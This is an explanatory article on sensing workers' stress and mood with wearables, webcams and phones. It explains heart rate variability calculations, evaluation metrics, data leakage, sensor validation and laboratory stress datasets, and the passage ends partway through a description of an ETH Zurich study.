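# Stress and mood sensing in real workplaces: sensor noise, confounds and the gap between laboratory and field results

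## What stress and mood sensing measures and how it is tested

Stress and mood sensing is the use of watches, phones, computers, cameras and microphones to estimate how stressed a person is, or how good or bad they feel. Most of it relies on passive sensing, in which devices collect data without asking the person to do anything. Occupational physicians have long recorded workers' heartbeats to judge physical and mental strain. Newer systems add machine learning, which turns the measurements into an estimate, such as "stressed" or "not stressed", for every few minutes or every day.

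These devices measure stress only indirectly. A smartwatch records light reflected from the skin, a laptop records when the user presses each key, and a statistical model estimates the person's state of mind from these data. Researchers make many choices in this process, and a study's main reported score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

### What the models try to predict

Acute stress is the reaction to an immediate demand or threat, such as an angry customer. It builds within seconds or minutes and usually passes. Daily perceived stress is a person's own judgement of how stressful the day was. Some questionnaires cover longer periods. The Perceived Stress Scale, which dates from 1983, measures perceived stress over the past month.

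Mood is broader than stress. Courtney and Dunton (2026), in *Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Methods in Health Research*, describe a momentary feeling by its valence (how positive or negative it is) and its arousal (how energised the person feels). Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data*, place stress at high arousal and low valence. Pleasant excitement also has high arousal, so a sensor that responds only to arousal cannot distinguish it from stress.

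Burnout develops over months and combines exhaustion, detachment from the job and a feeling of no longer doing the job well. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about work as a whole. A fast heart rate for ten minutes may be fair evidence of acute stress but almost no evidence of burnout.

### The signals

Every signal in the table also changes for reasons unrelated to stress, such as heat, coffee or a flight of stairs.

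| Signal | Usual device | Why it might reflect stress or mood |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Chest strap, smartwatch | Nerve signals and stress hormones speed up the heart |
| Heart rate variability (HRV) | Chest strap, smartwatch | The gaps between beats often become more even under stress |
| Electrodermal activity (EDA) | Electrodes on the wrist or fingers | Arousal activates the sweat glands, and damp skin conducts electricity better |
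| Skin temperature | Wristband, ring | Blood vessels near the surface narrow under stress, which cools the hands |
| Movement | Motion sensor in a watch or phone | Restlessness, inactivity and broken sleep may accompany stress or low mood |
| Typing and mouse use | Work computer | Haste, tension and distraction may alter speed, pauses and errors |
| Phone use | Smartphone | Calls, messages and screen time leave traces of sleep, social contact and workload |
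| Face | Camera | Expressions may reflect feelings, and faint colour changes in the skin follow the pulse |
| Voice | Microphone | Muscle tension and arousal may change pitch, loudness and speaking rate |

Much of the research relies on the heart, whose rhythm is adjusted by two sets of nerves. The sympathetic nerves speed it up, and the parasympathetic nerves, which reach the heart through the vagus nerve, slow it down. Sammito, Thielmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Guideline for the application of heart rate and heart rate variability*, written for occupational medicine, that mental and workplace stress generally weakens the parasympathetic influence, so heart rate rises and HRV falls. Shaffer and Ginsberg (2017) explain in *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* that the parasympathetic nerves act on the heart in less than a second, while the sympathetic nerves take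 more than five. Rapid changes from one beat to the next therefore come mainly from the vagus. Many of these changes follow the breath, because the heart speeds up as a person inhales and slows down as they exhale.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes and shows each beat as a sharp peak. Photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical method in smartwatches, shines light into the skin and times the arrival of each pulse of blood. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024) point out in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* that the PPG signal lacks sharp peaks, which makes it harder to time each beat exactly. Both methods produce a list of intervals between beats. Heart rate in beats per minute is 60,000 divided by the average interval in milliseconds (ms).

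### How to calculate RMSSD

RMSSD, a common measure of HRV, is the root mean square of successive differences. For *N* intervals, RR₁ to RR_N, the formula is:

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(RR_{i+1}-RR_i\right)^2}$$

If five successive intervals between heartbeats are 800, 830, 790, 810 and 850 ms, the differences between neighbours are 30, −40, 20 and 40 ms. The squares of these differences are 900, 1,600, 400 and 1,600, which average 1,125. The square root of that average is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), about 34 ms. The mean interval is 816 ms, a heart rate of about 74 beats per minute. A steadier series of 810, 815, 820, 815 and 820 ms has the same mean and heart rate, but its RMSSD is only 5 ms.

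If the sensor misses the beat between the second and third intervals of the first series, the two merge into a single interval of 1,620 ms, and RMSSD jumps from 34 to about 666 ms. A longer recording reduces the error, but one missed beat in five minutes of heartbeats like those in the first series would still double RMSSD, to about 69 ms. Since a high RMSSD normally goes with rest, this fault could make a tense worker look relaxed.

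Sammito and colleagues recommend recording for at least five minutes to assess mental workload. Shaffer and Ginsberg also give five minutes as the conventional minimum for RMSSD, though they list proposals for recordings as short as ten seconds. A single value means little in isolation because people differ so much, and the guideline recommends a baseline or repeated measurements of the same person under comparable conditions.

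Other HRV measures split the variation into slower and faster rhythms. Researchers have often treated the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power, LF/HF, as a gauge of the balance between the two sets of nerves. Sammito and colleagues include LF/HF among their recommended measures of mental workload, while Quigley and colleagues, writing in the same year, advise against using it as an index of sympathetic activity. Their physiological argument is strong: the two sets of nerves do not always act in opposition, and both can become more active at once. The ratio may still be useful for prediction, but it should not be treated as a direct measure of stress.

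### From signal to estimate

A call-centre worker might wear a wristband for four weeks. Researchers cut the recording into windows of, say, five minutes. For each window they compute features, which are summary numbers such as mean heart rate, RMSSD, the number of rises in skin conductance and the amount of movement. Some deep-learning models skip this step and use the raw signal. Each window also needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give.

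A classifier is an algorithm that learns to map features to labels. One popular type, the random forest, builds many decision trees, each from a different part of the data, and combines their predictions. If the label is a number instead of a category, researchers train a regression model, which might predict a stress rating of 3.4 out of 5. They then test either kind of model on data they kept out of training.

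In *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026) distinguish the input window, which supplies the features, from the output window, the period the prediction covers. A model is nowcasting, or estimating current stress, when the two windows coincide or overlap, and forecasting when the output window lies in the future. A system that prompts a worker to take a break during a difficult call needs nowcasting, with windows much shorter than a day.

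Researchers also have to convert ratings into categories before a classifier can use them, and they must choose the cut-off. Some of the studies that Sharma and colleagues reviewed apply one threshold to everybody, such as the midpoint of a 100-point scale. Others compare each rating with that person's own average. Suppose one worker gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2 out of 5, and a colleague gives 4, 4 and 5. Under the personal rule, the first worker's 2 counts as "stressed" and the colleague's 4s count as "not stressed". This rule is reasonable for modelling how one person's stress varies, but it would be a poor way to find the employee under the most strain.

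### Where the labels come from

In the laboratory, the experimenter imposes the stress. The best-known procedure is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes the standard version. Participants prepare for three minutes, then spend five minutes arguing that they are the best candidate for their dream job and another five doing mental arithmetic, such as repeatedly subtracting 17 from 2,023. A committee in white coats watches and gives no verbal or facial encouragement while a camera runs. The experimenters tell participants that they will evaluate their performance and analyse their voices.

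Good experiments include a control task. In the "placebo" version, participants also stand, talk aloud about a film, a novel or a holiday, and do simple sums, but without a committee or camera. This is meant to keep the physical and mental effort the same. Speaking and standing themselves change pulse and breathing, so if the stress task is compared only with sitting quietly, a model could score well by detecting speech.

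The Stroop test, which dates from 1935, produces mental conflict. Participants see the word "red" in green letters and must name the letters' colour while ignoring the word. Researchers can add pressure, as in *Impact of transcranial alternating current stimulation on psychological stress* (2025), which allows three seconds per answer and displays whether each answer was right. Other laboratories use ice-cold water or physical exercise to stress the body.

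Such experiments often label data by the phase in which it was recorded. Every window from the interview counts as "stressed" and every window from the rest period as "not stressed", even if the participant did not find the interview stressful. Schreiber and colleagues note that in WESAD, a public laboratory dataset, the experimental phases served as the standard even though participants had also rated their own feelings.

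Researchers do not know in advance when people will be stressed at work, so they ask them to report it. In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), people receive short questionnaires during their ordinary day, typically on a phone. The prompts may come at set intervals or at unpredictable moments, or participants may answer whenever a particular event occurs. Some studies let prompts expire so that late answers are not matched to the wrong stretch of sensor data. The answers serve as self-report labels, which have their own weaknesses.

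Many field studies ask participants to report their stress or mood only once a day. Sharma and colleagues count this as EMA, whereas Courtney and Dunton use that term only for several reports a day and call a single report a daily diary. An evening rating cannot show which ten minutes of the day were bad, and the most intense or most recent moment may dominate the rating.

### How to read the scores

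If 20 of the 100 windows in a test are stressed, the base rate, or share of stressed windows, is 20%. Accuracy is the share of all windows that the model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of its "stressed" alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of stressed windows that it finds. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of unstressed windows that the model classifies correctly.

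| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not stressed" | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Always answers "stressed" | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 50% |
| Finds 12 of the 20, with 16 false alarms | 76% | 43% | 60% | 0.50 | 70% |

The first model has 80% accuracy but detects no stress. The third is less accurate, but it is the only useful one. Balanced accuracy shows that the first two are useless, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% when there are two classes.

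F1 is less dependable than its popularity suggests because it varies with the base rate. If 70 of the 100 windows were stressed, a model that labeled every window stressed would reach an F1 of 0.82. Some researchers therefore report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Another option is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stressed window a higher score than a randomly chosen unstressed one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

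Precision also falls when stress is rare. If the third model still has a recall of 60% and raises false alarms in 20% of unstressed windows, then in an office where only 5 windows in 100 are stressed, it will detect 3 of them and raise 19 false alarms. About six in seven alerts will be wrong. A laboratory session that is half stress task by design does not reveal this drop in precision.

For models that predict a number, the usual measures are correlation and R-squared. Correlation (*r*) runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely predictions and ratings rise and fall together. R-squared compares the model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average rating. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and the value can be negative on new data. A model whose predictions are all two points too high can have a perfect correlation and a very poor R-squared.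 When data from many people are pooled, a model can achieve a fairly good correlation by separating habitually tense people from habitually calm ones, without predicting anyone's changes from day to day.

### How to split the data

A test score also depends on which data the researchers hold back. The simplest method is to set aside windows at random, which puts windows from the same person, and often from the same hour, in both the training and test data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with an invented example about Parkinson's disease. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten recordings of each person and a random split, a model can reach 100% accuracy by identifying each person from their walking speed and matching them to their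 diagnosis. On a new person, it does no better than about 50%.

The same shortcut works on stress data when some participants report stress much more often than others, and even without that difference, adjacent windows resemble each other. A random split tests only whether a model can fill gaps in a record it has largely seen, which few employers need. This flaw is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score.

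In a leave-one-subject-out test, researchers train the model on all participants but one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each participant. This matters for a general model, which the supplier trains on many people and applies to people it has not seen, because the test checks whether the model will work for a new employee on the first day.

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debate the limits of this test. Little objects that people can differ so much that the training data lack the pattern needed to predict the held-out person, which makes the model look worse than it could be. But a product meant for new users will face the same difficulty, so the low score is a fair warning. Little's stronger objection is that leaving people out does not guard against a confound that runs through the whole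 dataset. If every stressed nurse in a study works nights, a model can learn to detect night work and still pass the test. Varoquaux adds that one person's data make a small and unstable test set, and prefers to hold out 10 to 20% of the data at a time.

A personalised model, one that learns from or adjusts to a person's own data, needs a split by time. Researchers might train it on the call-centre worker's first three weeks and test it on the fourth. This tests whether the system will keep working for the same person after the calibration period. If the four weeks were shuffled, the model could be trained on Thursday's data and then tested on the day before.

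The most demanding option is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another, with different people and often a different device and workplace. This is the closest to how an employer would use a finished product. It exposes the model to distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it is used on. The second study may also have worded its questions about stress differently or asked them at other times of day, so a poor score can have several causes. Researchers have to vary these one at a time to find out which is responsible.

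## Comparisons of wearable sensors with reference instruments

To validate a wearable sensor, researchers record the same person with it and with a trusted reference instrument. The reference is usually an ECG for heart activity and a laboratory system with gel electrodes, traditionally on the palm or fingers, for electrodermal activity. They align the clocks, divide both recordings into the same time windows and calculate heart rate, RMSSD or skin conductance from each recording.

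Most studies then use Bland–Altman analysis, which summarises the differences between device and reference readings. The bias is the average difference, device minus reference. The limits of agreement lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below the bias, and about 95% of differences should fall between them. If a watch reads 10 beats per minute (bpm) too high for half the staff and 10 bpm too low for the rest, the bias is zero and the department's average is correct. The limits, however, run from about −20 to +20 bpm, because every individual reading is wrong by 10 bpm.

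### Optical pulse sensors

*Quality in Question* (Sinichi, Gevonden and Krabbendam, 2025) tested four optical (PPG) sensors against an ECG on 40 healthy people with an average age of 24. One was the EmbracePlus, a wristband that Empatica sells to researchers, which 34 of the participants wore. The others were two ear clips and an armband, all cheaper consumer devices. Participants sat with their eyes closed, counted down aloud from 1,022 in steps of 13, pressed a key in response to pictures of faces, stood, walked slowly and pedalled a stationary bike. The table gives the results for the wristband. The researchers compared RMSSD on a logarithmic scale, so the differences convert to ratios. A ratio of 1.4 means that the wristband typically read 40% too high.

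| Task | Heart rate bias (bpm) | Limits of agreement (bpm) | RMSSD, wristband ÷ ECG | RMSSD correlation with ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | −0.2 | −3.0 to 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.79 |
| Key-press task | −0.4 | −3.6 to 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| Standing | −0.6 | −7.6 to 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.49 |
| Arithmetic aloud | −5.8 | −23.3 to 11.8 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Slow walking | −5.4 | −24.8 to 14.0 | 4.3 | 0.34 |
| Stationary biking | −38.0 | −80.7 to 4.7 | 16 | 0.11 |

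At rest, the wristband measured heart rate accurately but overstated RMSSD by a factor of 1.4. During the arithmetic task, it overstated RMSSD by a factor of 2.5. The arithmetic result is the most troubling for stress research because participants sat with their hands on their thighs and barely moved their wrists, yet speaking and slight muscle tension were apparently enough to disturb the signal. With these errors, true RMSSD would have had to fall by about 45% from rest to arithmetic before the wristband typically showed any fall.

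Accuracy depends heavily on the sensor's position and design. During slow walking, heart rate from HeartMath, one of the ear clips, had a correlation of 0.999 with the ECG, but its RMSSD had a correlation of only 0.43. The "research-grade" wristband did not outperform the consumer devices in the seated tasks. Sinichi and colleagues point out that no regulation defines "research-grade" and that manufacturers apply the label themselves.

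The key-press task understates sensor error during desk work, because participants pressed the key only with the hand that had no sensor on it. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (2020) tested typing itself. Heart-rate error was higher during typing than at rest in every device, and in several it was nearly as high as during walking. Readings tended to be too low during typing and too high during walking. The EmbracePlus, however, read too low on average during slow walking, so no single correction for walking will suit every device.

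Errors can be large when people do a mixture of ordinary activities. In *A PPG Signal Dataset Collected in Semi-Naturalistic Settings Using Galaxy Watch* (2025), 23 people wore an optical sensor on each wrist, and the average heart-rate error was about 16 bpm on the left and 15 on the right. *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch* (Davis-Wilson, Hegarty-Craver and colleagues, 2025) followed five people who wore a Garmin watch and a chest-strap ECG through five days of normal life. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two devices give identical readings, was 0.59 for the typical interval between heartbeats and between 0.07 and 0.47 for the HRV measures. Five people are too few to settle how accurate the watch is, but the result fits the laboratory pattern, in which HRV is measured less accurately than heart rate.

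### Skin conductance at the wrist

The palm has more sweat glands than the wrist (*Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of Physiology and Emotion Monitoring*, 2023), but electrodes there get in the way of almost any job. Wristbands therefore measure at a less responsive site, usually with dry metal electrodes. *The temporal dynamics of dissociation* (2023), a research protocol, reports that some earlier studies found only moderate correlations between wrist and palm measurements.

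Two devices can disagree even on the same wrist. In *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026) placed the gel electrodes of a laboratory-type sensor, the Shimmer3 GSR+, about a centimetre from the dry electrodes of an EmbracePlus. They recorded 53 volunteers and kept the 41 for whom both signals were usable. Average conductance was 2.44 microsiemens on the Shimmer3 and 0.61 on the EmbracePlus.

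The two signals also rose and fell differently, which matters more than a constant difference in level for a model that uses only changes in the signal. Their correlation averaged 0.30 and was negative for seven people. Restricting the comparison to the period when participants sat still raised the average only to 0.35, so large movements cannot explain most of the disagreement.

The volunteers did a Stroop test and then walked along a real plank while a virtual-reality headset showed them an 80-storey drop. The Shimmer3 detected both stressors on all four measures of skin conductance. The EmbracePlus detected the plank walk on all four but the Stroop test on only two. During the Stroop test, it showed no increase in the number or total size of brief conductance responses, perhaps because many were too small to pass the usual threshold of 0.01 microsiemens. Office stress probably resembles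 the Stroop test more than the plank walk. The plank task also involved standing and walking, which could have raised skin conductance even without fear.

### Pulse from a webcam

A webcam can estimate heart rate from faint changes in skin colour as blood flows through the face. *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* (Finotti, Di Lernia and Tsakiris, 2026) tested this on 18 people who sat in daylight and kept their eyes on a cross. The webcam estimates had a bias of −1.5 bpm against an ECG, with limits of agreement from −7.4 to 4.4 bpm. The average error fell from 3.4 bpm for ten-second videos to 0.8 bpm for 100-second videos. The researchers rescheduled sessions when the light was poor, which an employer running such software all day could not do.

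In *Advancing remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) to facilitate cardiac monitoring in naturalistic settings*, Woelk, Garfinkel and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,436 videos of 77 people. Their best method had limits of agreement of −5.4 to 6.3 bpm for heart rate. For RMSSD, in a subset of 678 recordings, the bias was only 3.7 ms but the limits ran from −24 to 31 ms. Average RMSSD errors ranged from 11 to 49 ms across four software methods applied to the same videos.

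Women's RMSSD averaged 11 ms higher than men's on the ECG, but the camera data showed no significant difference. Woelk and colleagues conclude that average heart rate is the only webcam measure reliable enough to use for individuals. They consider the HRV estimates usable for comparing groups in large, carefully run studies, although the missed sex difference is a reason for caution in group comparisons too.

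Conversation also makes measurement harder. Woelk and colleagues cite an earlier 16-person test of the same processing method in which the RMSSD error was 4 to 5 ms while people read or watched a video and 14 ms while they talked. A system that monitors employees in video meetings would have to work while they talk.

Nasser, Baslyman and Elferik (2026) reviewed 20 studies of webcam stress detection in *When is rPPG physiologically valid for stress and workload monitoring?* Only five studies reported how well the camera's measurements agreed with a reference, and six used no physiological reference sensor. Nasser and colleagues judge inferences from heart rate variability recorded by webcams in uncontrolled settings "not defensible".

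### Where the noise comes from

A motion artifact is a false signal caused by movement of the body or the sensor. In an optical sensor, movement shifts the light source against the skin and pushes blood around under it, so the reflected light changes without a heartbeat. Rhythmic movement is especially troublesome because it resembles a pulse. If someone with a heart rate of 80 beats per minute walks at 110 steps per minute, the software may mistake the steps for heartbeats and report 110. Irregular movement hides some beats and creates false ones. *Guidelines for wrist-worn consumer wearable assessment of heart rate in biobehavioral research* (2020) suggests that erratic wrist movement and the position of the device may matter more than how hard a person exercises. This is relevant to cooks, nurses and warehouse packers, who use their hands almost constantly.

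A loose strap increases movement errors in pulse readings because the sensor slides and outside light leaks in. Looseness also breaks the skin contact that dry skin-conductance electrodes need. Sudden pressure on the device can cause a false rise in measured skin conductance. Tightening the strap helps up to a point, but too much pressure restricts blood flow near the skin and weakens the pulse signal.

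Darker skin contains more melanin, which absorbs light, so less reaches the sensor. In dim videos, Woelk and colleagues estimated that the mismatch between camera and ECG was 2.25 bpm greater for the darkest skin type they tested than for the fairest. In brighter videos, the difference was 0.21 bpm. Their study included no one with the darkest type on the six-point scale, and the study of the four wearables had no participants with brown or black skin, so neither result shows how well the devices work for the whole workforce.

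Cold hands also weaken the signal, because the vessels near the skin narrow and carry less blood. Stress narrows the same vessels, so it can degrade the pulse recording just when it matters most. *Heart rate variability* (2025), a review of HRV as a clinical marker, explains that the time the pulse takes to travel from the heart to the wrist changes with posture and temperature. These changes alter the measured intervals between beats, whereas a constant delay would cancel out when the software subtracts one beat time from the next.

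A low sampling rate adds error. *Affective forecasting dynamics as an early intervention target in depression* (2026) used wristbands that sampled the pulse 25 times a second, or once every 40 ms. If software takes the highest sample as the beat, its timing error has a standard deviation of 40/√12, or about 11.5 ms. At the EmbracePlus's rate of 64 samples a second, the standard deviation is 4.5 ms. Software can reduce the error by fitting a curve between samples. A high sampling rate does not guarantee good data, however. The Kyto ear clip in Sinichi and colleagues' study sampled 1,024 times a second but delivered no data in a quarter of the sitting sessions.

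### How timing errors inflate RMSSD

Small errors in beat times barely affect average heart rate, because a mistimed beat makes one interval too long and the next too short, and the two errors cancel in the average. They affect RMSSD more because it is calculated from the differences between neighbouring intervals, where the two errors add together.

Let *t*ᵢ be the true time of a beat and *e*ᵢ the error in measuring it. The difference between two successive intervals depends on three beats and equals *t*ᵢ₊₂ − 2*t*ᵢ₊₁ + *t*ᵢ. The error in that difference is therefore *e*ᵢ₊₂ − 2*e*ᵢ₊₁ + *e*ᵢ. If each beat's error is independent and has standard deviation *s*, the variance of the combined error is *s*² + 4*s*² + *s*², or 6*s*². Over many beats this gives:

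$$\text{RMSSD}_{\text{measured}}^2\approx\text{RMSSD}_{\text{true}}^2+6s^2$$

Suppose *s* is 10 ms and a worker's true RMSSD falls from 30 to 25 ms under stress, a drop of 17%. The measured value falls from √(900 + 600), about 38.7 ms, to √(625 + 600), or 35.0 ms, which is a drop of less than 10%.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent of one another and of the true intervals, that they average zero (or share a constant delay), and that the software neither misses beats nor detects false ones. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that *s* stays the same under stress. If the worker starts gesturing and *s* rises from 10 to 12 ms, the measured RMSSD under stress becomes 38.6 ms and the measured fall disappears. If *s* rises to 15 ms, the measured RMSSD becomes 44.4 ms and the worker appears to have relaxed.

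The same timing error distorts measured HRV more when true HRV is low. During biking, the average RMSSD on the ECG was only 6.7 ms. A timing error of 10 ms would raise the measured value to about 25 ms, nearly four times too high, even if the sensor found every beat. The wristband's actual error was far larger, and it detected only two-thirds of the beats.

Manufacturers' software can instead make RMSSD too low if it averages neighbouring intervals to steady the reading, because this removes real variation along with the noise. In the sitting test, the Kyto ear clip's RMSSD reading was about 24% too low. Smoothing could explain this, but the study did not establish the cause. *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* (2026) notes that manufacturers' proprietary algorithms differ, which makes readings from different brands hard to compare. Many phone apps also do not provide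 the raw data, so researchers cannot check for false beats.

A firmware update can alter a device's filtering mid-study. Every participant's RMSSD might then change in the same week, and an analyst could attribute the change to a new shift pattern or a reorganisation. None of the comparisons above tested a device before and after an update, so they don't show how large these changes are. Researchers can at least record the firmware version and, where possible, keep the raw signal.

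### Why missing data are not random

Software often discards windows of a recording in which the signal is too poor. The remaining data are cleaner but may no longer represent the working day. In a hypothetical example, a nurse's shift contains 60 calm windows and 40 stressed ones. Because she moves more under pressure, her watch yields usable data for 90% of the calm windows and 50% of the stressed ones. That leaves 54 calm and 20 stressed windows, so the share of stressed windows falls from 40% to 27%.

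Missing data can also exclude whole participants. Davis-Wilson and colleagues gave Garmin watches to 31 volunteers for up to six months and required at least 70% of the expected heartbeat data for their main analysis. Fifteen volunteers did not meet that standard. *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers* (Rana, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontline workers often stop wearing devices because of discomfort, privacy concerns or a lack of perceived benefit. Employees who distrust their employer may be both more stressed and less likely to wear the watch.

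Davis-Wilson and colleagues also tested how much data a five-minute window can lose by copying patterns of gaps from real recordings into good ones. At rest, removing 60% of the data changed the typical interval between beats by only about 1 ms. RMSSD differed significantly from its original value once 35% of the data was missing at rest, or 10% during light activity. With tens of thousands of windows, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so these thresholds should not serve as rules for when data are usable. More importantly, the researchers imposed the gaps without regard to how stressed anyone was, so the experiment shows how gaps affect the calculation but not the bias that arises when stress itself causes data loss.

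Validation studies also lose participants to faulty signals. Peeters and colleagues excluded 12 of their 53 volunteers because one of the two signals was faulty, and in seven cases it was the signal from the reference device. Woelk and colleagues excluded 20 people with poor ECG recordings, who were disproportionately men and people with a lower body mass index. Such exclusions are reasonable when the aim is to compare two working signals, but an employer also needs to know how often, and for which workers, the device will produce no usable signal.

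### What an accurate pulse cannot show

Nasser and colleagues distinguish measurement validity (whether a sensor measures heart activity correctly) from construct validity (whether that activity reflects stress). The comparisons above mainly address measurement validity, although Peeters and colleagues also tested whether skin conductance rose during two stressors. Even a watch that matched the ECG beat for beat could record a heart rate of 100 both after an argument with a customer and after a climb up the stairs, so the reading alone would not show which had caused it.

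A sensor that measures poorly can still produce a high stress-detection score. If the stressful task involves talking, a model can score well by detecting the noise that speech adds to the signal instead of detecting stress. Validation against an ECG therefore cannot replace tests of the stress model itself, such as the four-device comparison in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (Amin, Mishra and colleagues, 2025).

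## Laboratory stress experiments

Researchers usually test a stress model in a laboratory first because they can control when the stress starts and stops there. They fit volunteers with sensors, alternate stressful tasks with calm periods and train a classifier to tell the two apart. In an overview of such work, Schreiber and colleagues put most reported accuracies between 85% and 95%. These scores show that sensor recordings differ between the stressful tasks and the calm periods. But talking, moving or sitting differently can produce the same difference, so the scores are hard to interpret without the details of each experiment.

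### WESAD and SWELL-KW

In *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*, Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) recorded 17 graduate students at their own research centre and kept the data from 15, because sensors failed for the other two. Each student wore a chest device and a wristband. They all began by reading magazines for 20 minutes. Then, in an order that varied between students, they watched funny clips for six and a half minutes and took a ten-minute version of the Trier Social Stress Test in front of three people posing as human resources specialists.

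The stress test changed how the students felt. Average arousal was 2.5 on a nine-point scale after the reading and 6.8 after the stress test, while valence fell from 6.7 to 4.5.

In a leave-one-subject-out test, the best model used the physiological sensors on the chest and separated stress from the other two conditions with 93% accuracy. The wristband's physiological sensors gave 88%. About 70% of the windows were unstressed, so a model that always predicted "not stressed" would have scored about 70%. When the model also had to separate amusement from neutral reading, accuracy fell to 80%, and about half of the amusement windows were misclassified as neutral.

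The dataset's roughly 133,000 windows cover only about nine hours of recordings, with one stressful episode per person. Each physiological window lasted 60 seconds and began a quarter of a second after the one before, so neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. Schmidt and colleagues advised caution because the participants were few and similar in age.

SWELL-KW, released in 2014, is closer to office work. *Detecting work stress in offices by combining unobtrusive sensors* (Koldijk, Neerincx and Kraaij, 2016) describes how 25 people with an average age of 25 wrote reports and made presentations in three blocks. They had up to 45 minutes in the neutral block, and two-thirds of the time they had taken there in the time-pressure block. In the remaining block, eight emails interrupted them. A webcam, a 3D camera, logging software and body sensors recorded them throughout.

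A classifier distinguished neutral from stressful blocks with 90% accuracy. Posture was the most useful signal, followed by facial expression. Predictions from the sensor data were more accurate for mental effort, with a correlation of 0.82, than for perceived stress, which suggests that the sensors captured how hard people were working more than how they felt about it. Participants filled in the questionnaire once per block, so there are at most 75 effort ratings, and every minute of a block has the same rating.

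Radboud University's *SWELL-Knowledge Worker Dataset* (SWELL-KW) includes both raw recordings and ready-made features, so other groups can train models without running an experiment. Schreiber and colleagues mention a 2023 model that identified the working condition with 99.9% accuracy using only the dataset's heart rate variability (HRV) data. That accuracy is high enough that the result should be checked for data leakage.

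### VitaStress

Schreiber and colleagues also collected their own dataset, VitaStress (2025). They tested movement and physiology separately, which makes it easier to see what the classifiers relied on.

Their 21 volunteers, 18 of them men, had an average age of 24 and wore a medically certified wristband. For the neutral baseline, they sat in a comfortable chair and listened to calming sounds through noise-cancelling headphones. They also did three tasks that the researchers counted as stress:

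- They ran on a treadmill at three speeds, for two minutes each.
- They repeatedly subtracted 13 from a four-digit number. After each mistake they heard a noise and had to start again with a new number.
- They gave a five-minute speech about their strengths and weaknesses. No panel watched, but the researchers set up a camera and a microphone, which recorded nothing, and told the volunteers that psychologists would evaluate them later.

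The table shows the best accuracy among six algorithms in leave-one-subject-out tests. In the three-class version, the treadmill was one class and the two mental tasks together were another.

| Features | Neutral or stress | Neutral, exercise or mental stress |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and physiology | 89% | 77% |
| Movement only | 89% | 79% |
| Physiology only | 84% | 66% |

Adding heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature to the motion sensor data did not improve accuracy. With the random forest, the best algorithm on the full data, physiology alone scored 83%, compared with 89% for movement alone. Accuracy varied widely between the 21 participants, with a standard deviation of 11 or 12 percentage points, so the six-point gap does not prove that movement is the better signal. It is still a poor result for a physiological stress detector. Schreiber and colleagues do not report the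 accuracy of always predicting "stress", which makes the 89% harder to judge.

The motion sensor did well partly because running on a treadmill is easy to detect. Arm position probably helped too. An accelerometer registers gravity as well as movement, so its average reading depends on the angle of the wrist. The volunteers held their wrists stiller during arithmetic than at baseline, and readings related to posture helped to separate the two conditions.

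Exercise strains the body, and stress researchers often call it physical stress, but most of the volunteers reported feeling relaxed after the run. An employer looking for overburdened staff is not trying to detect physical strain, and a model trained to label exercise as stress could flag a warehouse packer as stressed for most of an ordinary shift.

More than 85% of the HRV values were missing during exercise, and many were missing during the speech. Heart rate and skin temperature were almost complete. Schreiber and colleagues suspect that movement disrupted the wristband's processing, and they dropped HRV and breathing rate from the models. The "physiology only" scores therefore don't reflect HRV, one of the most widely used signals in this field. The gaps suggest that this wristband would supply little HRV data for people who move or talk a lot at work.

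After every task, the volunteers' average self-rating was in the quadrant for low arousal and positive feeling. The average after the arithmetic was close to the middle of both scales, at 4.78 for arousal and 5.05 for valence. Some volunteers reported feeling stressed, and others may have felt relief by the time they filled in the form. But the labels count every minute of every task as stress, so the 89% measures how well the model recognised the tasks. The speech upset these volunteers less than the WESAD test upset its students, possibly because there was no panel.

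### The simulated office at ETH Zurich

For *The effects of acute work stress and appraisal on psychobiological stress responses*, Kerr, Naegelin and colleagues (2020) at ETH Zurich turned a laboratory into three offices. They randomly assigned 90 people, mostly university students, to one of three groups. Participants in all three groups played employees of an insurance company, copying handwritten forms into a computer, adding up sales figures and scheduling appointments.

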